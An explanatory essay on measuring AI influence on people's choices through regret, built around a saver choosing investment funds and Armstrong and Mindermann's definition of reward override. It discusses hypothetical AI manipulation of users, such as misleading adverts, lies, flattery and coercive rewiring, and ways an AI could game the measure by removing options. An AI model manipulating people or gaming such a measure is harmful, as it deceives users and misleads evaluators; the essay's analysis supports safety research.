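# Measuring AI influence on human preferences through counterfactual policy regret

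## Rewards, policies and regret

AI systems write adverts, recommend products and answer questions about money, all of which can change what people choose. AI safety researchers have looked for ways to measure this influence, and especially to distinguish influence that serves a person's interests from influence that works against them. One proposal borrows its measure from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. An evaluator assumes something about what the person wants, observes what the person does after an AI has acted, and measures how far that behaviour falls short of the best behaviour for getting what they are assumed to want. This shortfall is the person's *regret*. "Counterfactual policy regret" describes the idea reasonably well but is not an established term.

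Suppose a saver must put their money into one of three investment funds. The saver reads an advert that an AI system wrote for one of them and buys that fund, although another would have served them better. Can anyone quantify the harm to the saver's choice?

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the proposal in two 2017 forum posts, *Rationality and overriding human preferences* and *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values*. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) then included it in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, as part of a longer argument about inferring what people want from what they do. They published this work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), with the proposal in an appendix.

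Their opening example is close to the saver's. A system shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy the product, and naively infers that they really like it. The purchase looks the same whether the advert informed the buyer or misled them, so a measure needs evidence beyond the purchase to distinguish the two cases.

### Putting a number on the choice

We also need an assumption about what is good for the person, and the standard model for stating one is a Markov decision process. It has *states*, the situations a person can be in, and *actions*, the things the person can do in them. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The person begins in a fixed starting state, acts, moves to a new state, and acts again.

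A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action for every state. It covers states the person may never reach, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that these include states in which someone has manipulated or coerced the person. "Buy fund A after reading the factsheet and fund B after reading the advert" is a single policy, so the advert can change what the saver buys without changing the policy.

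A *reward function*, $R$, gives each pair of state and action a number for how good it is for the person. The *value* of a policy, $V_R^{\pi}$, is the total reward that a person who follows $\pi$ from the starting state can expect to collect. "Expect" has its statistical meaning here, an average over everything that chance might do. Write $V_R^{*}$ for the highest value that any policy achieves. Regret is then the gap between the two:

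$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}$$

It is zero when the person's policy is as good as any other under $R$, and it can never be negative.

For the saver, suppose that funds A, B and C are worth 10, 7 and 2. The process ends after one decision, so the value of a policy is the worth of the fund it picks. The best policy buys A, so $V_R^{*} = 10$. The saver buys B, the advertised fund, so $V_R^{\pi} = 7$ and the regret is $10 - 7 = 3$. Had the saver bought C, the regret would have been 8.

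These values are the ones expected at the time of the choice, so later luck doesn't change the regret. If fund A collapses the following year and fund B does well, the regret of having bought B is still 3.

The regret of 3 has no natural unit, though. If all three worths are multiplied by ten, the funds keep their order but the regret becomes 30. Armstrong and Mindermann keep every reward between −1 and 1, which limits the size of the numbers but does not settle the scale, since halving every reward also keeps them within bounds. It may help to divide the regret by the largest possible regret. The saver lost 3 out of a possible 8, or 37.5%, and that fraction stays the same when the units change. Calling a regret "high" requires some comparison of this kind.

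Regret also depends on the reward function, and this dependence is more serious. Somebody decided that the funds were worth 10, 7 and 2 to this saver, perhaps from forecast returns after fees. These values are the *presumed reward*, the reward function an evaluator assumes when computing a measure. If the saver cares about keeping their money out of tobacco, and B is the only fund without tobacco shares, then B may well be the best of the three for them, in which case the same purchase has zero regret.

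### What the saver would have done otherwise

Even with the reward settled, a regret of 3 describes only the saver's choice. Attributing any of that regret to the advert requires a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. Here the claim is about what the saver would have bought without seeing the advert. Influence, meaning any difference an AI makes to a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, is a comparison between what happened and what would have happened without the AI.

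Three savers might each read the advert, buy fund B and have a regret of 3, even though the advert affected them differently.

| Fund the saver would have bought without the advert | Regret without the advert | Regret with the advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (worth 10) | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| B (worth 7) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C (worth 2) | 8 | 3 | −5 |

The advert left the first saver worse off by 3, made no difference to the second, and left the third better off by 5. The regret in the third column is the same throughout because it measures the gap between the saver's actual choice and the best choice open to them. This comparison is also counterfactual, but its baseline is perfect decision-making rather than the absence of the AI.

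People are not very rational to begin with, so, as *Rationality and overriding human preferences* concedes, they show large regret even when the AI does nothing. Armstrong was content with this because an AI that had worked out what people want, and then stood by while they failed to get it, would not be a success in its role. That seems a reasonable standard for an assistant, but when it is used to assess an advert, it counts mistakes the saver would have made anyway against the advert. The natural remedy there is to subtract the regret under an *inaction baseline*, meaning what would have happened had the AI done nothing.

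In the table, the best available fund is worth 10 with or without the advert, so the two 10s cancel in the subtraction and the change in regret equals the value the saver lost. The value of the best option affects the result only if the AI changes the options as well as the choice. Suppose the advert includes a coupon that raises the value of fund A to 12, and a saver who was always going to buy B ignores the coupon and buys B. Their regret rises from 3 to 5, even though they hold the same fund as before and have lost nothing. An advert can therefore raise a person's regret without making them worse off, by improving an option they don't take.

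Nobody can observe the same saver both reading and not reading an advert. An evaluator has to estimate the outcome they can't observe, for instance by showing the advert to a random half of a large group and comparing the two halves. This estimates the average effect across the group, but not the effect on any one saver.

### Other things called regret

The words "policy", "counterfactual" and "regret" all have established uses nearby, and a reader who searches for the phrase will mostly find those.

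*Policy regret* comes from online learning, which studies a player who acts over many rounds and suffers a loss in each. The ordinary way to grade the player is to ask how much less they would have lost with some other sequence of actions, holding each round's losses as they were. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this breaks down when an opponent sets the losses and adapts to the player's past moves. The comparison then describes a strange situation in which the opponent reacts to the moves the player really made while the player secretly makes different ones. A player could even score well by provoking the opponent into punishing every action equally, since no alternative would then look any better. Policy regret replaces the comparison with the loss the player would have suffered had the opponent seen, and responded to,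 the other sequence:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_t)\right] - \min_{(y_1,\ldots,y_T)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y_1,\ldots,y_t)$$

Here $f_t$ is the loss in round $t$, which may depend on every move so far. The $X$s are the player's moves, and the $y$s are an alternative sequence from an agreed set, often the set of sequences that repeat a single action.

Arora and colleagues show that no player can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the opponent's memory is unlimited, though good guarantees are possible when it is bounded. In their proof of the first result, the opponent assigns every action a loss of 0 in the first round. If the player opened with a certain action $y$, every action has a loss of 1 in all later rounds. Otherwise, all later losses are 0. A player who opens with $y$ and plays 100 rounds has a total loss of 99. Their ordinary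 regret is 0, because within each round every action had the same loss. Their policy regret is 99, because playing any other action throughout would have given a total loss of 0. A follow-up, *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), states that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent.

The saver's regret has the feature that Arora and colleagues wanted, because computing $V_R^{*}$ involves running the alternative policy from the starting state and letting the world respond to it through the transition rule. But the numbers come from a different source. The player in a repeated game feels the losses and tries to learn from them, whereas an outside evaluator supplies the saver's rewards by assumption.

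*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced *counterfactual regret* for solving games such as poker, where players cannot see each other's cards. It breaks a player's overall regret into pieces, one for each situation the player can distinguish. It is called counterfactual because each situation is weighted as if the player had done everything possible to reach it, so its weight depends only on the cards and the other players' choices. A program that reduces these pieces also reduces its overall regret, and if it does this while playing against itself, it approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Zinkevich and colleagues used this method to solve simplified versions of limit Texas Hold'em with as many as $10^{12}$ states, a hundred times larger than earlier methods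 had managed. The method does not involve an AI acting on a person or a baseline in which an AI does nothing.

The most closely related work is a model of how people state preferences. Developers often train AI systems by showing people two short stretches of behaviour, asking which is better, and inferring a reward function that would explain the answers. They usually assume that people prefer the stretch that collected more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose instead that people prefer the one with less regret. Regret here is the value lost by not acting optimally, summed over the steps, which is very nearly the definition used in the saver's case.

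*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the two assumptions make very different predictions. Each step in a task has a reward of −1, so two paths of two steps each have the same total reward, −2. The first path consists of optimal moves and has a regret of 0. The second ends two steps further from the goal than it began, and its regret is 4 because it wastes two steps and takes two more to undo. The usual assumption predicts that people will be split evenly between the paths, while the regret model, in its basic form, predicts that about 98% will choose the first. When Knox and colleagues collected real preferences in a grid-world driving task, the regret model predicted them better.

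Knox and colleagues use the same quantity, regret, but infer in the opposite direction. They start from what people say they prefer and try to recover an unknown reward, while the measure of AI influence starts from a presumed reward and calculates the regret. Their model also depends on people recognising good decisions when they see them. Knox and colleagues expect this to hold less well where people lack expertise, as is probably the case when choosing an investment fund.

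Finally, regret in this sense is separate from the emotion. A saver who never hears of fund A may be content with B and still have a regret of 3. Another saver who buys A and watches it crash feels awful but has a regret of zero. Armstrong makes this distinction in *Normative assumptions*, a post on inferring human values that deals with "human regret, not regret in the machine learning sense". The feeling is still some evidence about the reward function. If someone is glad to receive a sword and sorry to receive a phone, that is a reason to think they value the sword more, and experimenters do ask people whether they regret their choices. But Armstrong acknowledges that the regret people express depends on who is listening, since they hide their disappointment from a formal relative who has just given them a present. A commenter adds that if someone regretted every choice they made, their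 regret would be no evidence of what they wanted.

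## Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of reward override

The regret formula evaluates a person's policy and does not include an AI. In their appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann add an AI that can act, so that the model can be used to judge what an AI has done to someone. They want to detect when an AI is *overriding* a person's reward function. The term covers manipulative adverts, which they regard as a very mild case, as well as propaganda, drug injections and coercive brain surgery. The model represents all of these as the AI making the person follow a different policy.

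### An environment with a switch

The construction makes two copies of every state in the environment the person acts in, one labelled 0 and the other 1. The label is fixed at the start and affects only how the person behaves, not which actions they can take or where those actions lead. Under label 0, the person follows their usual policy $\dot\pi$. Under label 1, they follow a policy $\pi^a$ that is optimal for some reward function $R^a$, which need not be their own.

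The AI acts once, before the person does anything. If it chooses 0, the person starts under label 0 and behaves as usual. If it chooses $(1, R^a)$, where $R^a$ can be any reward function, the person starts under label 1 and from then on maximises $R^a$ perfectly. An advert that sells the saver fund C can be modelled with an $R^a$ that equals 1 for buying C and 0 for buying anything else.

The model can represent any behaviour the AI might induce, even though no real advert turns its reader into a perfect maximiser. Every policy, however muddled, is optimal for the reward function that gives 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to every other action, so the AI can produce any behaviour by choosing the matching $R^a$. The model is unrealistic in other respects. A single move by the AI fixes the person's behaviour permanently, whereas a real advertiser can try again and a real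 saver can recover from an advert. The AI also can't change the environment itself, so it can change which fund the saver buys but not which funds are on sale.

What the person wants under label 1 is a matter of interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a *planner*, the map from a person's reward to their policy, which contains all their rationality and bias. A pair is *compatible* with the person's behaviour if $p(R)$ is the policy they follow. Several pairs are compatible with an overridden person's behaviour, including one in which the AI has changed what they want, and the behaviour can't show which pair is right. Armstrong and Mindermann are most interested in the pair that has the same reward function, $\dot R$, under both labels. Its planner is fully rational under label 0 but outputs $\pi^a$ under label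 1, whatever the reward. On this reading, the AI has taken away the person's ability to act on their reward without changing the reward itself.

### Equation 1 and Definition 11

To make "overridden" precise, Armstrong and Mindermann define the regret of an AI's action $a$. In simpler notation than theirs, it is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(a) = \max_{b} V_{\dot R}(b) - V_{\dot R}(a) \qquad (1)$$

$V_{\dot R}(b)$ is the value, measured by $\dot R$, that the person attains if the AI does $b$, and the maximum is over all the actions open to the AI. The person follows $\dot\pi$ if the AI leaves them alone and $\pi^a$ if it doesn't. The equation subtracts the value of what the AI actually did from the value of the action that would have turned out best for the person. The value of each alternative takes into account how the person would react to it, as in the policy regret of Arora and colleagues.

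Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the person's usual policy is already optimal for $\dot R$. Leaving the person alone then gives them the highest possible value, $V_{\dot R}^*$, so its regret is 0. The regret of installing $\pi^a$ is $V_{\dot R}^* - V_{\dot R}^{\pi^a}$, which is the person's own regret under the new policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann's Definition 11 starts from a compatible pair $(p, R)$. The AI's action overrides the person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their policy "leads to high regret for R".

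Equation 1 compares one AI action with the AI's other actions, while Definition 11 concerns the person's policy, which is naturally compared with the best policy a person could follow. In the appendix the two always agree, even without the assumption that the person is rational. The AI may choose $R^a = \dot R$, which installs the best policy for the person's own reward, so the best AI action always achieves $V_{\dot R}^*$ and Equation 1 always equals the person's regret. The two differ once the AI has a more limited set of actions, as any real advertising system does.

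Armstrong and Mindermann also give no number at which regret becomes "high" enough to count as override. This is slightly odd, because Armstrong had previously recorded overriding with a yes-or-no flag, and in *Rationality and overriding human preferences* he explains that he dropped it partly because it did not allow for degrees. Definition 11 makes override a yes-or-no matter again. Equation 1 is probably best read as the measure, and "override" as a loose name for its high values.

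### Three standards of comparison

Once the AI's actions are limited, an evaluator can compare the outcome with ideal behaviour by the person, the inaction baseline, or the outcome of the best action open to the AI. The last comparison is the one in equation 1.

Left alone, a saver would buy fund B, worth 7. An AI system could show them an advert for fund C, worth 2, and they would buy it, or it could tutor them in comparing funds, and they would buy fund A, worth 10. The table's final column describes a system that cannot tutor.

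| What the AI does | Fund the saver buys | Regret against the ideal | Change in regret from inaction | The AI's own regret, with no tutor among its options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B (worth 7) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Advert | C (worth 2) | 8 | +5 | 5 |
| Tutor | A (worth 10) | 0 | −3 | – |

If the system can tutor, its own regret is 3 for doing nothing, 8 for the advert and 0 for tutoring, the same as the regret against the ideal. If it can't tutor, doing nothing is its best option, so its own regret matches the change from inaction.

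The AI's own regret can also match neither of the other two measures. Suppose that the system can't tutor but can remind the saver to compare fees, and that a reminded saver buys A half the time and B the other half, for an expected value of 8.5. The advert's regret is still 8 against the ideal and 5 against inaction, but the AI's own regret for showing it is now 6.5, because the reminder was available. Doing nothing has a regret of 3 against the ideal, 0 against inaction and 1.5 against the reminder.

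In symbols, write $V(a)$ for the value the saver attains after the AI does $a$, and $V(0)$ for the value after it does nothing. As long as the AI leaves the funds themselves alone and doing nothing is one of its options,

$$V^* \;\geq\; \max_b V(b) \;\geq\; V(0).$$

Each standard subtracts $V(a)$ from one of these three quantities. Regret against the ideal is therefore never smaller than the AI's own regret, which is never smaller than the change from inaction. For a given saver and system, the differences between the three results are the same whichever action the AI takes. In every row of the table, for example, regret against the ideal is 3 more than the change from inaction.

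All three standards therefore rank the AI's actions in the same order, and an engineer who only wants the system to pick its best action can use any of them. But they put zero in different places, which matters a great deal to a regulator who has to decide whether the system did anything wrong.

Each choice of zero has a weakness. The AI's own regret depends on what its builders enabled it to do. If a system must show an advert for either fund C or a fourth fund worth 0, its own regret for showing the advert for C is 0, although the saver loses 5 compared with seeing no advert. The appendix avoids this case because the AI can always do nothing there, but a company could still lower its system's regret by removing the system's ability to tutor.

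Changing the presumed reward can change all three results. Suppose again that the saver wants to avoid tobacco, so that funds A, B and C are worth 3, 10 and 2 to them. Doing nothing now has a regret of 0, the advert has a regret of 8, and the tutor, who steers them to fund A, has a regret of 7. The tutor was the best of the AI's actions and is now nearly as bad as the advert, although the saver and the tutor behave exactly as before. The three standards agree here because the saver would have made the ideal choice without help, which is the situation Armstrong and Mindermann assumed.

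### No natural zero

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their definition has no natural zero or default. An AI that does not help a person become perfectly rational also counts as overriding their reward. In the table, the system that does nothing has a regret of 3 against the ideal, so if 3 counts as high, it has overridden the saver's reward by leaving them alone. This is much broader than the ordinary meaning of "override", since someone who fails to correct a stranger's arithmetic has not usually overridden the stranger's preferences.

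The opposite case, in which an AI forcibly rewires a person into a perfect maximiser of $\dot R$, is more troubling because the AI then has a regret of exactly 0, the best possible score. In *Rationalising humans*, Armstrong argues that if a person is less than perfectly rational, an AI that values outcomes by the person's reward does better by coercively remaking them than by leaving them as they are. He accepts that this would be fine if the reward function captured everything the person cared about. But many people value their own identity and freedom from coercion, and he finds it hard to see how to write that as a reward. A footnote in the appendix makes the same point, using the terms "mental integrity" and "self-determination" for the missing concepts.

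Changing the baseline doesn't solve this problem. Measured against inaction, the forcible rewiring scores −3, the same as the tutor. Evaluators would still have to define inaction, which is difficult. And because the three standards differ only by fixed amounts, evaluators can't use any of them to distinguish an AI that teaches the saver to choose fund A from one that compels the saver to choose it.

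In both *Rationality and overriding human preferences* and *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values*, Armstrong suggests a different test that might distinguish incompetence from an overridden reward. The test is how sensitive the person's behaviour still is to their reward once the AI has acted. A merely incompetent person would behave quite differently if they wanted something else, though never very well, while a person whose reward the AI has overridden would behave the same way whatever they wanted.

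Two savers each buy fund C, with a regret of 8. The first misread the fee table, but would have noticed the label on fund B and bought that instead if they had wanted to avoid tobacco. The second saw an advert so effective that they would have bought C whatever their preferences. Sensitivity distinguishes these savers even though their regret is the same. It also identifies the forcible rewiring, since a saver who has to buy fund A would buy it even if they hated tobacco, whereas the tutor's pupil would use what they had learned to find a different fund.

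This test seems closer than regret to what people ordinarily mean by having their preferences overridden. The appendix partly reflects it in the planner that ignores the reward under label 1, but Definition 11 does not use it. Sensitivity is harder to observe than a purchase because it depends on what the person would have done if they had wanted something else. Most persuasion would presumably leave some sensitivity intact, so this test needs a threshold too.

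When the process has several steps, the ideal standard has another problem, because regret measured against it includes every later mistake. Suppose the saver buys fund B and then sells in a panic the next year, which costs them 4 and would have cost them 4 with any fund. They end up with 3 when the best policy would have given them 10, so their regret is 7. In a footnote about a different problem, how to quantify a single bias, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest comparing a person's policy with the same policy improved at one turn only. Here, the comparison is with a saver who bought A and still panicked, and who would have ended up with 6. The purchase therefore accounts for 3 of the 7, and the panic for the other 4.

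### When the AI changes the options

In the appendix, the AI changes only the person, not the world. Real systems often change both. For example, a shopping assistant decides which products to list, and a trading app decides which funds to offer.

*Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values* measures regret as $V^*(R|A) - V^{\pi}(R|A)$. Both values are conditional on the AI's action $A$, so the ideal is the best the person could do after the AI has acted. Armstrong's example is an AI that can secretly inject someone with heroin. On their own, the person would choose a feast, with an enjoyment of 1/2. After the injection they choose more heroin, with an enjoyment of 0. The feast is still available, so their regret is 1/2, which seems right. But if the AI had also taken the food away, heroin would have been the only choice left and the regret would have been 0.

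The same thing happens with the funds. A saver who would buy B in any case has a regret of 3. If the AI removes fund A, B becomes the best fund available and the regret falls to 0, even though the saver still buys B. If the AI removes B as well, the saver has to buy C and loses 5, but the regret is still 0 because C is the only fund left. An AI that removes every option but one always achieves zero regret by this measure. Arora and colleagues found much the same loophole in ordinary online-learning regret.

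A little algebra shows where the trouble comes from. Let $V^*_a$ be the best value the person could attain after the AI does $a$, and let $V_a$ be the value they do attain. Let $V^*_0$ and $V_0$ be the same quantities when the AI does nothing. The regrets in the two cases are $V^*_a - V_a$ and $V^*_0 - V_0$. Subtracting the second from the first and collecting terms gives

$$\Delta \mathrm{Reg} = \underbrace{(V^*_a - V^*_0)}_{\text{change in the best attainable value}} - \underbrace{(V_a - V_0)}_{\text{change in the value attained}}$$

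Regret can fall because the person does better or because the best they could have done gets worse. The following table separates these two causes for a saver who would buy fund B on their own and have a regret of 3.

| What the AI does | Best attainable value | Value attained | Change in the best attainable value | Change in the value attained | Change in regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors the saver, who buys A | 10 | 10 | 0 | +3 | −3 |
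| Removes fund A | 7 | 7 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Removes funds A and B | 2 | 2 | −8 | −5 | −3 |
| Shows an advert for C | 10 | 2 | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Removes fund A and shows an advert for C | 7 | 2 | −3 | −5 | +2 |

The first three rows have the same change in regret, although the saver gains 3 in one, breaks even in another and loses 5 in the third. The last two rows show a problem with the measure that is almost as serious. Removing the best fund before showing the advert reduces the change from +5 to +2, which makes the advert look less harmful.

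Equation 1 avoids this flaw because its reference point is the best value the person would have attained after some other AI action, including actions that leave fund A on sale. If the tutor is one of the system's options, removing fund A has a regret of 3, the same as doing nothing, and removing both A and B has a regret of 8. Definition 11 is ambiguous on this point. An AI "puts the human in a situation", and an evaluator could compute the best policy starting either from that situation or from before the AI created it.

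Decision theorists have met the same ambiguity. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) study people who try to minimize their own regret. They define an option's regret relative to a *menu*, the set of options it is compared with. Earlier choices rule out some plans, and it is unclear whether these forgone plans should stay on the menu. Some theorists think it is irrational to care about options that are no longer available. Halpern and Leung reply that people often do care, as when someone weighing job offers thinks of the career they might have had. In their example, a student with an exam in two days procrastinates if the menu drops forgone plans but not if it keeps them. They therefore allow the menu used to calculate regret to differ from the menu the person now chooses from.

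The argument for retaining lost options seems even stronger when the goal is to measure an AI's influence. An evaluator judging the system that removed a fund can hardly ignore that fund, though a saver deciding what to buy today may sensibly do so. If the evaluator computes the ideal from the funds that would have been on sale without the AI, the best attainable value is the same with or without the AI. The change in regret is then just the value the saver lost, which is 0 when the AI removes fund A and +5 when it removes both A and B.

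That fixes the false improvement but hides a loss. The saver who would have bought B anyway can no longer change their mind and buy A, and a measure based only on the value attained ignores this. Reporting the two terms of the split separately is therefore more informative than adding them up.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) provides a precedent for looking at the best attainable value alone. It proposes penalising an AI for changing the best value it could attain, compared with doing nothing. The penalty averages the size of this change over many reward functions, counting increases as well as decreases. It concerns the AI's own ability to pursue other goals, but an evaluator could apply the same idea to a saver. For the reward used here, removing fund A would have a penalty of 3, while the advert for C would have a penalty of 0 because fund A is still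 available. A measure of attainable value would therefore detect interference with the saver's options but miss persuasion, so it cannot replace the other half of the split.

### The problem of scale

Regret has no natural unit, since doubling every reward also doubles the regret. To call a regret "high", an evaluator has to normalize it so that it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

*Relative regret* is the regret divided by the best attainable value. The saver who buys B loses 3 out of 10, or 30%. This percentage stays the same if all the values double, but it changes if they all rise by the same amount. If every fund is worth 10 more, the saver loses 3 out of 20, or 15%, even though the differences between the funds haven't changed.

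Turner proposes *proportional regret* instead. It divides by the whole range from the best policy to the worst:

$$\mathrm{PropRegret}(\pi \mid R) = \frac{V_R^* - V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^* - V_R^{\min}}$$

Here $V_R^{\min}$ is the lowest value that any policy attains. If all policies have the same value, the person's choice of policy makes no difference, and Turner sets the proportional regret to 0. Otherwise it runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. This calculation gave 37.5% for the saver who bought fund B. The advert for C raises the saver's proportional regret to 100%, and the tutor lowers it to 0%.

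The fraction does not depend on the units of value, because multiplying every value by a positive number $m$ and adding a constant $c$ leaves it unchanged. The numerator and denominator are each a difference between two values, so $c$ cancels within each. Both differences become $m$ times as large, so $m$ cancels in the fraction. *STARC* (2023), a method for measuring how far apart two reward functions are, also normalises regret by the range of possible returns.

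Proportional regret still has several problems, including a new sensitivity to options that nobody takes. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that ordinary regret doesn't change when someone adds a *dominated* option, one that is worse than an existing option whatever happens. Adding one can change proportional regret a great deal. Suppose the AI shows the advert for C and also lists a fraudulent fund worth −50, which the saver ignores. The range grows from 8 to 60, and the proportional regret of buying C drops from 100% to about 13%. Removing a bad option can raise proportional regret, even when the AI does it to protect savers. If the AI removes fund C, B becomes the worst fund on offer, and the proportional regret of buying B rises from 37.5% to 100%.

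*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) presents a benchmark that grades language models' decisions about when to ask a user for clarification. Its normalised regret uses answering immediately as a baseline, instead of the worst option. A model scores close to 0 if it does as well as a reference planner, close to 1 if it does as well as answering immediately, and above 1 if it does worse than answering immediately.

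The same idea would work for the saver, with inaction as the baseline. Doing nothing would score 1, the tutor 0, and the advert 8/3, or about 2.7. This puts the ideal and the inaction baseline on a single scale, and a fraudulent fund that nobody buys doesn't affect it. But the scale fails for people who choose well on their own. If a saver would have attained an expected value of 9.9 without the AI, the advert's score is 80. If they would have attained 10, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the score is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero.

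Removing the units also doesn't make one person's regret comparable with another's. Suppose two savers each have a proportional regret of 37.5%. One is wealthy and has lost the price of a dinner, while the other is a pensioner who has lost a winter's heating. Proportional regret treats the gap between best and worst as equally important to everyone. Economists and philosophers call this the *zero-one rule*. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub discusses Hausman's argument that this rule is unfair but is the only way to compare people's preferences. Weintraub disputes that it is the only way.

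*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists several other ways to set the scale, including one that uses the gap between the best and average options rather than between the best and worst. The average fund is worth 6.33, so on that scale the saver who buys B has lost 3 out of 3.67, or 82%. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equalising the variance of people's utilities instead. An evaluator who adds up an advert's effects across many savers has to choose one of these methods, and the choice is partly an ethical one about how much each saver's losses should count.

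Rescaling also doesn't settle what the presumed reward should be. Turner proves that if the reward function changes sign, so that the best outcomes become the worst, a proportional regret of $x$ becomes $1 - x$. The saver who buys B goes from 37.5% to 62.5%, the advert for C goes from the worst possible action to the best, and the tutor goes from best to worst. So if an evaluator can't rule out either a reward function or its negative, every policy has a proportional regret of at least 50% under one of them.

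## Whether high regret amounts to manipulation

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that evaluators can use a person's reward function to separate "legitimate optimisation", such as an informative advert, from "illegitimate manipulation", such as a manipulative one. For a saver who sees an advert and buys fund C, this amounts to an argument along these lines:

1. The saver has a reward function.
2. The advert raised the saver's regret under that reward function.
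3. Influence that raises a person's regret is illegitimate.
4. So the AI that wrote the advert manipulated the saver.

We assume for now that the evaluator knows the reward function, though whether anyone can know it is a separate problem. Funds A, B and C really are worth 10, 7 and 2 to this saver, who would buy B without the AI.

Even then, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because threats are also illegitimate and most writers distinguish coercion from manipulation. If the argument works, it shows only that raised regret is a sure sign of manipulation. An evaluator who wants to detect manipulation also needs to know that manipulation always raises regret.

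### Caring how the choice came about

The saver wants some outcomes more than others, but a reward function may not capture everything they value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences in general fail to capture the full content of what people value. In *Preferences over non-rewards*, a post about values that don't fit neatly into his own model, Armstrong raises the more specific worry that people judge a situation partly by how they got into it, and resent it much more if someone forced or manipulated them into it.

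Suppose an AI adviser falsely tells the saver that fund A will close to new investors tomorrow. The saver buys A instead of B, as they had planned, so their regret falls from 3 to 0. When they discover the lie, they are furious, and would have given up 4 units of value to avoid it.

A reward function can include this resentment if the state records what has happened so far, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that a state can contain the whole history. After the lie, funds A, B and C are worth 6, 3 and −2. The lie lowers all three values by 4, so this loss cancels out of any regret measured against the best choice still open to the saver. The saver has 6, which is the most they could now have, so their regret is 0. Equation 1 does better here because it compares the lie with the AI's other actions. Doing nothing would have left the saver with 7, so the lie has a regret of 1, or of 4 if the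 AI could have honestly tutored the saver into choosing A.

The appendix rules out this possibility, though. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the person's reward to the overridden states by ignoring the label, 0 or 1, so a given purchase is worth the same to the person whether or not an AI has overridden them. An evaluator could drop that assumption, but would then have to decide which histories carry the penalty. If the penalty is for manipulation, the evaluator must know what manipulation is before calculating the measure that was meant to identify it. Asking people what they resent would be of limited help. Armstrong thinks that people's ideas of acceptable manipulation change and are full of inconsistencies, and that far too many people believe they are immune to advertising.

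### Manipulation that adds no regret

If the saver feels no resentment, perhaps because they never discover the lie, the lie about fund A gets the same score as honest tutoring, a fall in regret of 3. Most people would still say that the AI manipulated the saver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) notes that manipulation sometimes benefits its target, and that few if any people defend the view that it is wrong only because it harms the target. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of organ donation. Registrations rise greatly when the form makes people donors unless they opt out, because changing a default takes effort. Some might call this beneficial manipulation, while others might say it is still harmful because it replaces people's own deliberation.

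Armstrong and Mindermann concede part of this in their footnote about "mental integrity" and "self-determination", which the formalism lacks. They have in mind an AI that overrides irrational people to improve them, but the concession applies equally to a lie told in the saver's interest.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two objections to manipulation. The Kantian objection is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist objection is that it replaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake with the choices of outsiders, who are likely to lack critical information that those people have. If the AI knows the saver's reward exactly, most of the welfarist objection disappears, but the Kantian objection remains even if regret is 0.

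Flattery can be manipulative without changing the choice. For example, a saver has already picked fund A for its low fees when an AI adviser remarks that only a shrewd investor would have noticed it. The saver buys A as planned, and their regret is 0 with or without the remark. If the flattery had no effect, it was at most an attempt at manipulation. But it may have changed the saver's reason for buying the fund from its low fees to the pleasure of feeling shrewd. The philosopher Massimo Renzo would count this as manipulation. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and someone can fall short in that effort by doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

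A policy pairs situations with actions and does not record reasons, but the saver's reasons might still affect later choices. If fund A doubled its fees, a saver who had bought it for its low fees would sell, while the flattered saver might keep it. Regret is calculated from what can happen after the starting state, so it would reflect this difference only if the evaluator's model gave the fee rise some chance.

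### Regret without manipulation

Definition 11 depends only on whether the person's regret is high. To say that an AI raised that regret, an evaluator has to compare it with the regret under inaction, holding the funds fixed.

Even with both corrections, very different kinds of influence have the same result. In each row below, a saver who would have bought B buys C instead.

| Why the saver buys fund C | Change in regret | Is it manipulation? |
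|---|---|---|
| An advert exploits a bias they don't know they have | +5 | Yes, on most accounts |
| They misread an accurate table of fees | +5 | No |
| A trading app threatens to close their account if they don't | +5 | No, it is coercion |
| An AI adviser recommends it, using out-of-date fees | +5 | Usually not |

Even an accurate table can be used to manipulate, because people can be manipulated with true statements. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who tells another person about real, recent plane crashes to stop them from boarding a plane. Similarly, an AI system might choose a table layout because it has learned that savers misread it and buy fund C. The table would still be accurate and the regret would still rise by 5, but this now looks like manipulation because of the system's reason for choosing the layout, which the regret calculation does not include.

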